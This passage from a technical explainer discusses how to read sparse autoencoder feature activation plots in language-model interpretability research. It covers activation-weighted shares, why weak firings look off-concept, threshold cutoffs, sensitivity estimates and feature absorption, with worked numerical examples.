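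where a is the activation and p(a) is the fraction of tokens in that bar. The heights add up to the feature's average activation, which is its expected value. If s(a) is the on-concept share within a bar, the weighted on-concept share is

Σ a · p(a) · s(a) / Σ a · p(a)

Tokens with zero activation add nothing to either sum, so it makes no difference whether p(a) includes them.

For example, suppose a feature has 900 weak firings and 100 strong ones:

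| Firings | Activation of each | On-concept firings | Total activation | On-concept activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 weak | 0.5 | 225 (25%) | 450 | 112.5 |
| 100 strong | 8 | 98 (98%) | 800 | 784 |
| All 1,000 | – | 323 (32%) | 1,250 | 896.5 (72%) |

If every token counts equally, 32% of the feature's activating tokens are on-concept. Weighting tokens by activation strength raises that share to 72%. For the chess feature, which has a smaller share of weak firings, weighting raises it from 75% to about 90%, if we use the midpoint of each activation range as the strength of every token in it.

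This kind of disagreement came up over a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by Templeton and colleagues' own grades, the text at the feature's median firing is irrelevant to the bridge. A commenter replies that strength matters and suggests dividing the sum of on-concept activations by the sum of all activations, which is the formula above. Both could be right, as in the invented example, where the median firing is weak and has a 75% chance of being off-concept, but most of the total activation is on-concept.

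When tokens are weighted by strength, firings below the very strongest still have influence. The table shows how firings and total activation are distributed for any feature whose activations follow an exponential distribution with mean m.

| Activation | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| below m | 63% | 26% |
| m to 3m | 32% | 54% |
| above 3m | 5% | 20% |

The expected-value plot for such a feature therefore mostly reflects moderate activations, and its tallest bar is at m instead of next to zero. Most lists of top texts would come from firings above 5m, which make up 0.7% of firings and only 4% of the total activation.

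A weighted share is harder to estimate from a random sample because it depends heavily on a few strong firings. In the invented example, a sample of 20 firings has a 12% chance of containing no strong ones, and the estimated weighted share would then be around 25% instead of 72%. A sample of 1,000 labelled firings is only about as informative as 236 equally weighted ones. Sampling evenly across the activation intervals and then reweighting, as described earlier, reduces this problem.

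### Do strong activations matter more?

Weighting by activation makes sense if a feature's effect on the model is roughly proportional to its activation. This is close to true in a one-layer model. Removing a feature subtracts its activation times its direction, f·d, from the activation vector. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector, the rest of the model just multiplies it by fixed weights to get the logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Removing a feature with twice the activation therefore changes each logit by about twice as much.

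Bricken and colleagues tested this kind of effect by setting their Arabic feature to zero. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, more so where the feature had fired strongly than where it had fired about half as strongly. In their expected-value plot, most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic script.

Even in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on probabilities isn't proportional to its activation. Suppose each unit of the chess feature's activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "pawn" and leaves the other logits unchanged.

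| Probability of "pawn" without the feature | With an activation of 0.5 | With an activation of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.28% | 35.5% |
| 99% | 99.22% | 99.98% |

The second activation is 16 times the first. It raises the probability of "pawn" about 120 times as much as the first does when that probability starts at 1%, but only 4.5 times as much when it starts at 99%.

For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues say that the case for weighting rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments. They note that when activations are small enough, larger ones must have larger effects, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. But this argument doesn't help much when comparing an activation of 0.5 with one of 8.

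A formula in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes it easier to see what the weighting leaves out. The paper estimates the effect of an edit by multiplying the edit by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation vector moves. If the edit removes one feature, the estimate for a single token is

−f(x) · (d · ∇F(x))

where F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An expected-value plot uses f(x) but ignores the part in brackets, as if it were the same for every token. In practice it varies. The chess feature could have an activation of 6 on a token where the next word is already certain, so that removing it changes almost nothing. The full formula is also only an approximation, since the gradient can change as the feature is removed.

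Several experiments suggest that the effect in deeper models is far from linear. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes moving gradually from one text's activation vector to another's. The output barely changed within what the paper calls stable regions, then changed sharply at their boundaries, which became sharper with more training and in larger models. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also describes models as robust to small changes, more so in some directions than in others.

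If a feature's weak firings are too small to cross a boundary, weighting by activation still gives them too much influence, because they have almost no effect. An activation far beyond a boundary may have little more effect than one just beyond it, in which case weighting also exaggerates the strongest firings. These experiments artificially change a vector, so they are only indirect evidence about natural weak firings.

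Changing the strength of a feature that is already active is a more direct test. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports Lindsey's finding that removing a feature affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling its activation did. If the effect were proportional, the two changes would move the output by equal amounts in opposite directions. Lindsey also found that reducing the activation affected the output almost as strongly as removing the feature. However, performance doesn't change in proportion to the logits. If a feature has already raised the right token's probability to 99%, doubling the feature can't improve the prediction much, even if its effect on the logits is linear.

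How two features compare can also depend on strength. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) tested features that weren't active in a text by pushing the activation vector along their directions. Features from ordinary SAEs changed the output more than features from one newer type of SAE, but the gap shrank as the pushes got longer.

How often a feature fires is also a poor guide to its importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared features from 20 SAEs of four types. Rarely firing features were more likely to affect the output in every type except TopK, where frequently firing features were more likely to. The paper's measure of causal effect is sensitive to firing strength, and it attributes the TopK result to a link between how often those features fire and how strongly. Because the paper compares different features, it doesn't show whether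 one feature's strong firings matter more than its weak ones.

The weighted share can change a lot if a feature's effect isn't proportional to its activation strength. The table shows the recalculated share for the invented feature with 900 weak firings and 100 strong ones.

| Assumed effect of a firing | On-concept share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| the same at any strength | 32% |
| proportional to the square root of the activation | 47% |
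| proportional to the activation | 72% |
| proportional to the square of the activation | 96% |
| none below an activation of 1 | 98% |

If strong firings have any more effect than weak ones, the share rises above 32%, so for a feature like this the plain count probably understates the concept's importance to the model. The 72% is much less certain and is better described as a share of activation than of effect.

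### Choosing between the two

The count is usually the right choice for monitoring. Suppose a company wants an alert whenever the chess feature fires above some threshold. A false alert wastes about the same amount of a reviewer's time whether the activation was 4.1 or 7.9, so the relevant figure is the number of tokens above the threshold. A threshold of zero would produce 800 alerts, 75% of them correct. A threshold of 4 would produce 280 alerts, 98% of them correct, but would miss 325 of the 600 chess terms on which the feature fires. The weighted figure of 90% doesn't describe the alerts at either threshold.

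Weighting tokens by activation strength is more useful than counting them for estimating which kinds of text account for most of a feature's effect on a model's output. It takes little computation, because it needs only the activations and labels that the histogram already uses. For one particular output, it's better to set the feature to zero on that text and measure how the output changes.

Someone who plans to switch a feature off everywhere should look at both plots, because many small effects can add up. In the invented example, weak firings account for 36% of the total activation. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that a model may use a feature's weak activations in other computations, so removing the feature could damage unrelated abilities. The commenter also says, without giving data, that removing weak activations hurts predictions less than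 removing strong ones but still matters.

The post also suggests printing the percentage of firings beside each group of sample texts, such as "0.4% of activations". If each group's on-concept share is also printed, readers can calculate the overall on-concept share by count and closely approximate the share weighted by strength.

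## Why do weak activations so often look off-concept?

Many small errors can push a feature's activation slightly above zero, but few can push it far, so mistakes collect at the weak end of the plot. Some weak activations aren't mistakes, though. The text may involve a related idea, or the feature's label may be wrong.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example is feature 34M/31164353, from the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Weaker ones also occur on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus gives lower grades to texts with weaker activations.

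Three other features follow the same pattern. One fires on neuroscience books and courses, and on psychology and related philosophy. Another fires on tourist attractions such as the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. The third, labelled "transit infrastructure", fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, but also weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

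These four features have unusually straightforward labels, so a typical feature's weak activations may match its label less often. In a separate comparison, Templeton and colleagues graded randomly chosen features and randomly chosen neurons from the previous layer. The features were significantly more specific than the neurons, even with their off-concept weak activations.

### Five possible causes

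Bricken and colleagues had already seen the problem in their Arabic feature, which is on Arabic script only 25% of the time when it is barely active. They offered three hypotheses:

- The proxy is imperfect. For example, the feature fires on a newline character, which the proxy scores as non-Arabic, just as it mislabels punctuation in Hebrew.
- The model is imperfect. It has only one layer and often receives an Arabic character as two tokens, so it may be unsure what it is reading.
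- The SAE is imperfect. If the model uses more features than the SAE has room for, the missing ones may show up as weak activations spread across many of the learned ones.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues list five explanations that partly overlap with these. The table adds what each one predicts and how to test it.

| Explanation | Texts to expect at the weak end | Test |
|---|---|---|
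| Activation reflects the model's confidence | ambiguous ones | Put a clarifying clue before the token. |
| The feature fires weakly on related ideas | clear cases of a neighbouring concept | Add the same clue. The weak firing should remain. |
| The SAE is imperfect | topics with no feature of their own | Train a larger SAE and see whether a new feature takes over. |
| Other features interfere | texts that strongly activate overlapping features | Subtract those features and recalculate the activation. |
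| The label is slightly wrong | texts that share something the label omits | Write a new label and grade fresh texts with it. |

If activation reflects confidence, weak activations should be off-concept fairly often. When a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain, it should stay dry three times out of four. Likewise, if 25% of the text that barely activates an Arabic feature is Arabic, that could be exactly the right share. The DNA feature in the same one-layer model roughly fits this explanation. It may stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence, when a token such as "CAT" could still be an ordinary word, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature.

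Confidence is a less convincing explanation for Claude 3 Sonnet. A commercial model probably doesn't suspect that instructions about through-holes are about trains.

To test whether the bridge feature tracks confidence or fires weakly on related ideas, one could compare its activation on "bridge" in "We walked across the bridge" with its activation when the sentence starts with "In Prague" or "In San Francisco". The city has to come first because later words can't affect an earlier token's vector. If the feature tracks confidence, it should activate moderately on the sentence without a city and almost not at all on the Prague sentence. If it fires weakly on related ideas, it should still activate on the Prague sentence, even though the location is clear.

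Related ideas and interference are harder to tell apart. Templeton and colleagues found that the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, have directions close to that of the bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and features for tourist attractions in other countries are further still. Features with closer directions therefore tend to have more closely related meanings, and an Alcatraz text could activate the bridge feature just because the two directions overlap.

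We can use the encoder formula to check whether overlap explains a weak activation. Suppose the Alcatraz feature is active at 8 on some token, and the dot product of its direction with the bridge feature's encoder weights is 0.3. It then adds 2.4 to the bridge feature's total before the ReLU. If the bridge feature's activation was 1.4, subtracting the Alcatraz feature would turn it off, and we could attribute the activation to overlap. If the activation was 4, subtracting it would leave 1.6, which something else in the vector must account for.

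Interference from unrelated features can also add up. Suppose 300 other features are active on each token, close to the maximum average that Templeton and colleagues report. Suppose also that each has an activation of 3 and an overlap with the bridge feature of either +0.01 or −0.01, at random. Most of the contributions cancel, but the total still varies from token to token, with a standard deviation of about 0.52. If the bridge feature has a bias of −2, the total will exceed 2 and turn the feature on by accident for about 59 tokens in a million.

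That error rate is tiny, but if only 10 tokens in a million refer to the bridge, accidental firings will outnumber correct ones by about six to one. Nearly all the accidental firings will be very weak, since only about four tokens in a billion would reach an activation of 1 by accident. So even if a feature represents only the bridge, its median firing can be on irrelevant text because the bridge is a rare topic.

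These accidents should differ between models, since each model arranges its directions differently. Bricken and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this from two one-layer models. The models' matching Arabic features have similar effects on Arabic output tokens, but their much smaller effects on other tokens, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference, are relatively uncorrelated. Comparing the texts that weakly activate each feature would test the idea more directly.

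Weak activations often look off-concept partly because the SAE is imperfect. The reconstructions for Claude 3 Sonnet explain at least 65% of the variation in the activation vectors, and only about 12 million of the roughly 34 million features in the largest SAE are alive. Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model can list them all. A text about one of the other boroughs might weakly activate the features for neighbouring boroughs, and a grader would probably mark those activations as off-concept.

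Larger SAEs can make finer distinctions. The smallest of the three has one San Francisco feature, which corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If a feature fires weakly on related concepts because they lack features of their own, those firings should become rarer in larger SAEs, where more of these concepts have one. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature already has nearby features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, so a missing feature is a poor explanation for any weak firings on those two places.

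The last explanation is that the label is wrong. Templeton and colleagues tested possible labels for a feature that fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. "Python typos" was too narrow, because the feature also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. "Typos" was wrong too, because the feature didn't fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It did fire on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so they labeled it "errors in code".

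The transit feature might also benefit from a broader label. Tunnels, bridges, wormholes and through-holes are all ways through or across something, and a label based on that would cover the mechanical instructions that seem out of place. But a broader label will nearly always cover more of the activating texts, so it also needs to lead to predictions that could fail. If this one is right, the feature should also fire on corridors, drainpipes and perhaps the eye of a needle. If it doesn't, "transit infrastructure" is still the better label, and the through-holes need another explanation.

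More than one of these causes can affect the same feature, and different causes may dominate at different activation strengths. Grades can help separate them. Grade 0 means the text is no more related to the label than ordinary internet text, so a description of Alcatraz should usually get at least a 1. Many grades of 1 or 2 would point to related ideas or a label that is too narrow, while many grades of 0 would point to interference or other noise. Reading the texts is still necessary, because texts about a second, unrelated concept would also get grades of 0.

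The question remained open after 2024. In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the features active on the same text in different languages and found that longer samples shared more active features. One explanation they consider is that spurious weak activations dominate the comparison, either because the model has low confidence or because the SAE is imperfect.

The overlap measure divides the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either, so an activation of 0.1 counts as much as one of 10. Suppose two translations share 60 strongly active features, and each has another 40 weak, accidental ones that the other lacks. The overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%, but it would be 100% without the accidental activations. Weak activations can therefore distort any analysis based only on whether a feature is active.

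### Is the feature misnamed?

The forum post discussed earlier, which criticised the bridge label, argues that a label is misleading if it doesn't fit the median firing, and that nearly all the evidence for this one comes from the high end of the range. The researchers named the feature after its strongest examples, displayed those examples, and tested its effect by setting it to ten times its maximum activation instead of, say, a tenth of it.

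A second forum post similarly concludes from the same plots that the labels are reliable only above an activation of about 0.3 to 0.4, and that few firings are that strong.

Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and say the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They don't claim that a feature's label fits its weak activations. They also report that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can make the weak range more specific without much increasing the SAE's reconstruction error.

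The critics are right that someone who knows only that the bridge feature is on, and not how strongly, shouldn't conclude that the text mentions the bridge. The cutoff of 0.3 to 0.4 is less useful, because it comes from looking at a few plots, and activation scales differ between features.

However, a feature can represent a single concept even if its median firing is on an irrelevant text. In the interference example, the feature represented only the bridge, but about six in seven of its firings were accidental. To show that the name is wrong, critics would need to find a pattern in the weakly activating texts that the name leaves out. The listed landmarks are some evidence of such a pattern, and a label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly other landmarks" would be more accurate. But if the median text is irrelevant to the bridge, landmarks probably account for only a minority of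 the firings.

The rounding result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because reconstruction error is squared. If a feature's direction has length 1, removing an activation of f changes the squared error on that token by

f² + 2f(r · d)

where d is the feature's direction and r is the part of the vector that the SAE had already failed to reconstruct. If r has no component along d, only f² remains. Take the invented feature from the discussion of weighting, with 900 firings at 0.5 and 100 at 8. Removing all the weak firings would add 225 to the total squared error, while removing the strong ones would add 6,400. The weak firings make up 90% of the total number and 36% of the total activation, but only 3.4% of this measure. A small increase in error is what we'd expect whether or not they mean anything.

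Rounding every feature at once is a harder test, since small errors add up. If a token had 200 features active at 0.5, with directions at right angles to each other, removing them all would add 50 to the squared error, nearly as much as removing one feature at 8. Templeton and colleagues don't give the threshold or say how much the error increased, so it's hard to judge how much was lost. A better test would run the model on the rounded reconstruction and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

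Part of the disagreement is about what a label is for. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers mix up different kinds of criteria. Some are inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. It treats only two criteria as essential: the unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

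By that standard, the share of firings on the bridge can't show whether the feature is monosemantic. A monosemantic feature could have many irrelevant firings because of noise, and a feature with a clean plot might still have no effect in the model. A practical solution is to publish the label with the activation range where it holds.

### Cutting off the weak range

If weak activations are the least specific, rounding them to zero always makes the plot look cleaner, but it also makes the feature miss more of its concept. The table shows both effects for the invented chess feature, using 1,000 chess terms that it should fire on.

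| Smallest activation kept | Firings left | On chess terms | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 800 | 600 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 500 | 470 | 94% | 47% |
| 4 | 280 | 275 | 98% | 28% |
| 6 | 110 | 110 | 100% | 11% |

A cutoff at 2 seems worthwhile here because it removes 170 mistakes along with 130 correct firings. Raising it from 4 to 6 is a bad choice for nearly any purpose, because that removes only five mistakes along with 165 correct firings.

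JumpReLU SAEs build the cutoff into the encoder. If z is the total that a ReLU would normally receive, the activation is

f = z if z is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise

where θ is a positive threshold that each feature learns during training. With θ = 2, the chess feature would still have an activation of 6.2 on "bishop" in a chess report, but its 1.1 on the church bishop would become zero. Lowering the bias by 2 would also remove the church bishop, but it would reduce the chess bishop to 4.2.

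The training penalty usually changes too. An ordinary SAE pays for the total strength of its activations, so a very weak firing costs almost nothing. A JumpReLU SAE usually pays a fixed price for every active feature, whatever its strength. To see the effect, suppose a vector contains an amount p of one feature's direction, and the SAE can choose any activation f for it. With a penalty of λ per unit of strength, it minimises

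(p − f)² + λf

The best activation is p − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With a fixed penalty c, the best activation is the full p when p² is greater than c, and zero otherwise. The table uses λ = 2 and c = 4.

| Amount of the direction in the vector | Activation with a penalty on strength | Activation with a fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 6.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

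A penalty on activation strength shrinks every activation and leaves some just above zero, so the histogram continues to the left edge. A fixed penalty for activating at all leaves a gap between zero and the smallest activation whose benefit outweighs the penalty. A real encoder only approximates these ideal choices, but a JumpReLU plot is empty between zero and the threshold θ. Its lowest bar may therefore correspond to the second or third bar of an ordinary plot, and comparing the lowest bars of the two would unfairly favor the JumpReLU feature.

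In a TopK SAE, a feature is active only if its score is among the k highest, so the cutoff changes from token to token. A score of 3 may be too low on a word that many features respond to, while 0.3 may be enough on a word that few respond to. The histogram therefore thins out towards zero without a sharp edge.

TopK keeps the k highest-scoring features on each token, which can include some noise. If k is 50 but ten features are enough to represent a comma in a plain sentence, other features with small positive scores can fill the remaining 40 places. A reader of a TopK plot should check whether the weak off-concept activations are mostly on such simple tokens. If they are, they may be due more to the fixed k than to the concept.

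Neither design guarantees that a feature has learned its concept more precisely, since applying a cutoff to an ordinary feature after training also gives a cleaner histogram. A fair comparison would set the ordinary feature's cutoff so that both features detect the same share of the concept, then compare their specificity. For example, the ordinary chess feature with a cutoff of 2 detects 47% of chess terms with 94% specificity. If the JumpReLU feature also detected 47%, it would need a specificity above 94% to do better.

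### Features that are active on much of the text

Some features fire so often that a cutoff near zero barely helps. These dense features may be active on a tenth of all tokens or more, and simple arithmetic limits how well any rare concept can describe them. Even if a feature fires on every occurrence of its concept,

specificity ≤ base rate / feature density

If chess terms make up 0.1% of the corpus and a feature is active on 10% of it, at most 1% of its firings can be on chess terms. The made-up chess feature usually given as an example has a density of 0.08%, below the 0.1% base rate, so all of its firings could be on chess terms.

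This check requires only the feature density and a rough idea of how common the concept is, so it works without labelled texts. If a dashboard lists a density of 10% and the label "Golden Gate Bridge", the label can describe at most a tiny fraction of the firings. The rest could come from interference or from a common property that nobody thought to look for.

A dense feature might track something that every token has to some degree, such as its position in the text. A weak activation would then correctly indicate a low value, and colouring the bars as on-concept or off-concept would be the wrong way to plot it. A scatter plot of activation against position would show any relationship between them. The usual colours would still work for a dense feature that tracks a common grammatical category such as nouns, because nouns are common enough that a feature can fire often and still be specific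 to them.

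## Does the plot show how much of the concept the feature misses?

The plot doesn't show this, because it leaves out tokens with zero activation, and every miss is one of those tokens. The bars would have the same colours whether the feature missed 5% of its concept or 95%. With two extra numbers, a reader can calculate how much the feature misses.

### From specificity to sensitivity

There are two ways to work out the fraction of all tokens on which the feature is on and the concept is present. One is specificity × feature density, and the other is sensitivity × base rate. Since these must be equal,

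sensitivity = specificity × feature density / base rate

For the invented chess feature, this gives 0.75 × 0.0008 / 0.001, or 60%, which matches the two-by-two table.

For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues report a specificity of 81% and a base rate of 0.13%. If the feature's density is 0.1%, which is a guess and not a figure from their paper, its sensitivity is 0.81 × 0.001 / 0.0013, or about 62%. The sensitivity would be 31% at a density of 0.05% and 93% at 0.15%. The density can't be much above 0.16%, because the feature would then fire on more Arabic tokens than the corpus contains.

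All three numbers have to come from the same corpus and the same labelling rule. If the density comes from a dashboard's web text and the base rate from the Pile, and Arabic is twice as common in one as in the other, the answer will be wrong by a factor of two. A result above 100% means there is such a mismatch.

Bricken and colleagues also report that the Arabic feature's activations have a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy's label over 40 million tokens, which narrows the range for this feature. If a feature fired at one constant strength on part of a rare concept and on nothing else, its correlation with the concept would be about the square root of its sensitivity. Off-concept firings and variation in strength can only lower the correlation, so the sensitivity must be at least the square of the correlation. For the Arabic feature that is 0.74², or about 55%, which puts the density between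 roughly 0.09% and 0.16%. The assumed 0.1% is within that range, but towards the low end.

The square of the correlation is a minimum rather than an estimate. The base64 feature has a correlation of 0.38, so its square is only 14%, probably mostly because the proxy is too broad.

A second histogram would show the misses directly. It would take all the tokens that belong to the concept, including those with zero activation:

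| Activation | Chess terms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| above 0, up to 2 | 130 |
| 2 to 4 | 195 |
| 4 to 6 | 165 |
| 6 to 8 | 110 |

This plot is rarer because it needs labels for tokens on which the feature is off, and there are vastly more of those.

### When another feature covers the gap

In five of the random examples that Bricken and colleagues show for the Arabic feature, the feature stays off at the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another feature specific to Arabic script, A/1/3134, fires in exactly those places.

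The main feature also typically misses the first token of a character that the tokenizer splits in two. It fires only on the second token, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. If all Arabic characters were split this way, a feature that fired only on the second token of each would have a sensitivity of 50% by token, even though it would detect every character.

Gaps like these become more common as an SAE gets more features. In the smallest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained on this model, with 512 features, a single feature seems to activate on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 features, there are three:

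| Feature | Fires mostly on |
|---|---|
| A/1/2357 | letters in base64 strings |
| A/1/2364 | digits in base64 strings |
| A/1/1544 | base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text |

The digit feature is useful because the tokenizer would have merged a single digit with any digit that followed it. A single-digit token therefore shows that the next token won't start with a digit, and this feature promotes digits much less than the letter feature does. The clue to the third feature was the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

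Bricken and colleagues call it feature splitting when a concept with one feature in a small SAE has several more specific ones in a larger SAE. An SAE with 16,384 features has many more than three for base64. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model has clusters of very similar features, which a small SAE represents with fewer features. Features can also merge as the SAE grows, so the splits don't form a neat tree.

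Splitting can lower a feature's sensitivity without changing the colours of its plot. If a concept split evenly into three features that fired on nothing else, each would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 33%. This does little harm if the researcher can find all three, since together they cover the concept. Labelling each feature more precisely would also remove the apparent misses.

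### Feature absorption

Some gaps don't follow any rule that a label could include. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. First letters are a convenient test because anyone can check the right answer for every word. They prompted the model with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activation vectors at the words to be spelled. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled vectors.

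In one SAE, feature 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, an average of specificity and sensitivity that falls sharply if either is low, is 0.81, so its sensitivity is at least 68%. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

The direction of feature 1085 includes a small component of "starts with S". It is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as feature 6510's direction is, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues set feature 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085 before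 zeroing it. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

The cause is the SAE's training penalty. Suppose that the vector for "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. The SAE can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature on "sand" | 1 | 1 |
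| "Starts with S" feature on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Direction of the "short" feature | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Absorption halves the total activation without making the reconstruction worse. If the penalty also accounts for the length of the direction, the reduction is smaller, from 2 to 1.41, because the combined direction has a length of 1.41. In SAEs with a fixed penalty per active feature, absorption removes the penalty for one feature, and in TopK SAEs it frees a slot for another feature.

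This works only because the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The same could happen to any concept that contains narrower concepts, so a chess feature might stay off on "Kasparov" if the SAE has a separate feature for him.

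Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary slightly in the artificial data. Its activation typically fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific feature was also present, and it reached zero only if the general feature was unusually weak. A real activation plot may therefore include weak activations on clear examples of the concept, and a cutoff that removes weak activations would turn those examples into misses.

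To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for the letter were inactive. They counted a case only if one other feature had a dominant effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The resulting count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where the effect is spread across several features. The method also can't find cases after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

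They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active per token. First-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse in SAEs with many. A reader who chose an SAE for its clean plots could therefore choose one whose features miss more of the concept.

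### Can better training prevent it?

Newer training methods reduce absorption. *C²R* reports an absorption score of 0.20 for a standard TopK-type SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 0.06 for its own method. An earlier method scored 0.061. A stronger setting of C²R lowered the score to 0.04, but the SAE's reconstructions then preserved the model's predictions less well. Across the 26 letters, features that seldom fired did not have significantly more absorption.

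According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), absorption in the SAEBench benchmark gets worse as SAEs get wider, except in Matryoshka SAEs. These train nested groups of features, and the first group has to rebuild the vector on its own, which favours general features. *HiPACE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs did best in SAEBench with a moderate number of features active per token.

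*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters, which are an unusual kind of concept, to families of concepts. It reports two scores. The first counts only cases in which the main features are completely off and another feature accounts for at least 40% of the probe's signal. The second also includes partial absorption, because it measures how much of the signal comes from other features when the main ones supply too little.

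### Finding texts that the feature should fire on

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to quantify than specificity. To measure specificity, they only had to grade texts that activated the feature. Measuring sensitivity requires choosing texts about the concept without using the feature, and it is hard to generate such texts without bias. For example, they may include too many obvious cases. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, like the chess feature that fires only on openings, and this problem gets worse for abstract concepts.

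Random text avoids the first problem, but rare concepts require a lot of labeling. Someone who wants 100 chess terms has to label about 100,000 tokens. Finding 100 examples of a concept that makes up ten tokens in a million means labeling ten million. The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If a grader wrongly marked just 0.1% of other tokens as chess terms, the chess feature's measured sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 30%.

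Templeton and colleagues made one basic check. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature fired strongly on all of them, and no other feature had a higher average activation on any of the examples they show. This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to the English name, but weak evidence about its sensitivity in general, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is a very clear reference to the bridge. Even if the six examples were a random sample of references, six out of six would only support a lower bound of 61% on sensitivity.

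Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a broader test, which the company asked readers to treat as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each were to the concepts of the four features whose plots Templeton and colleagues had published. The test used a lenient rule that counted a feature as detecting its concept if it fired on any token in the snippet.

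There were too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three mostly did not fire, even on snippets highly relevant to their labels. For example, the brain sciences feature was off throughout a passage on how nerve fibres regrow after an injury, which Claude had rated ten out of ten for relevance. The plots for all three features show high specificity at strong activations.

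Other features were more sensitive to these concepts. For tourist attractions, a feature for the history of such places fired in every snippet rated nine or ten. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, which needn't involve the brain. Anthropic also found features that fired on some of the text the main features missed, including one that fired very close to the word "brain", where the main feature was often off. But the researchers couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept with a set of interpretable features.

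### Testing features on newly written texts

Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity without relying on a label. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, ten of them among the texts that activate it most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts without seeing a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

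In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of these fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) did not, and 23 (1.7%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Some of the 82 may have fired so rarely by chance, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would fire on five or fewer out of ten texts about 15% of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 23.

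A low score could also mean that the new texts were bad imitations. To check, human annotators compared 62 of the new texts that failed to activate the feature with examples that did, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found this trend in all seven types of SAE they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, so less absorption doesn't guarantee that a wider SAE will miss less. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more features were active per token, as in the first-letter experiments.

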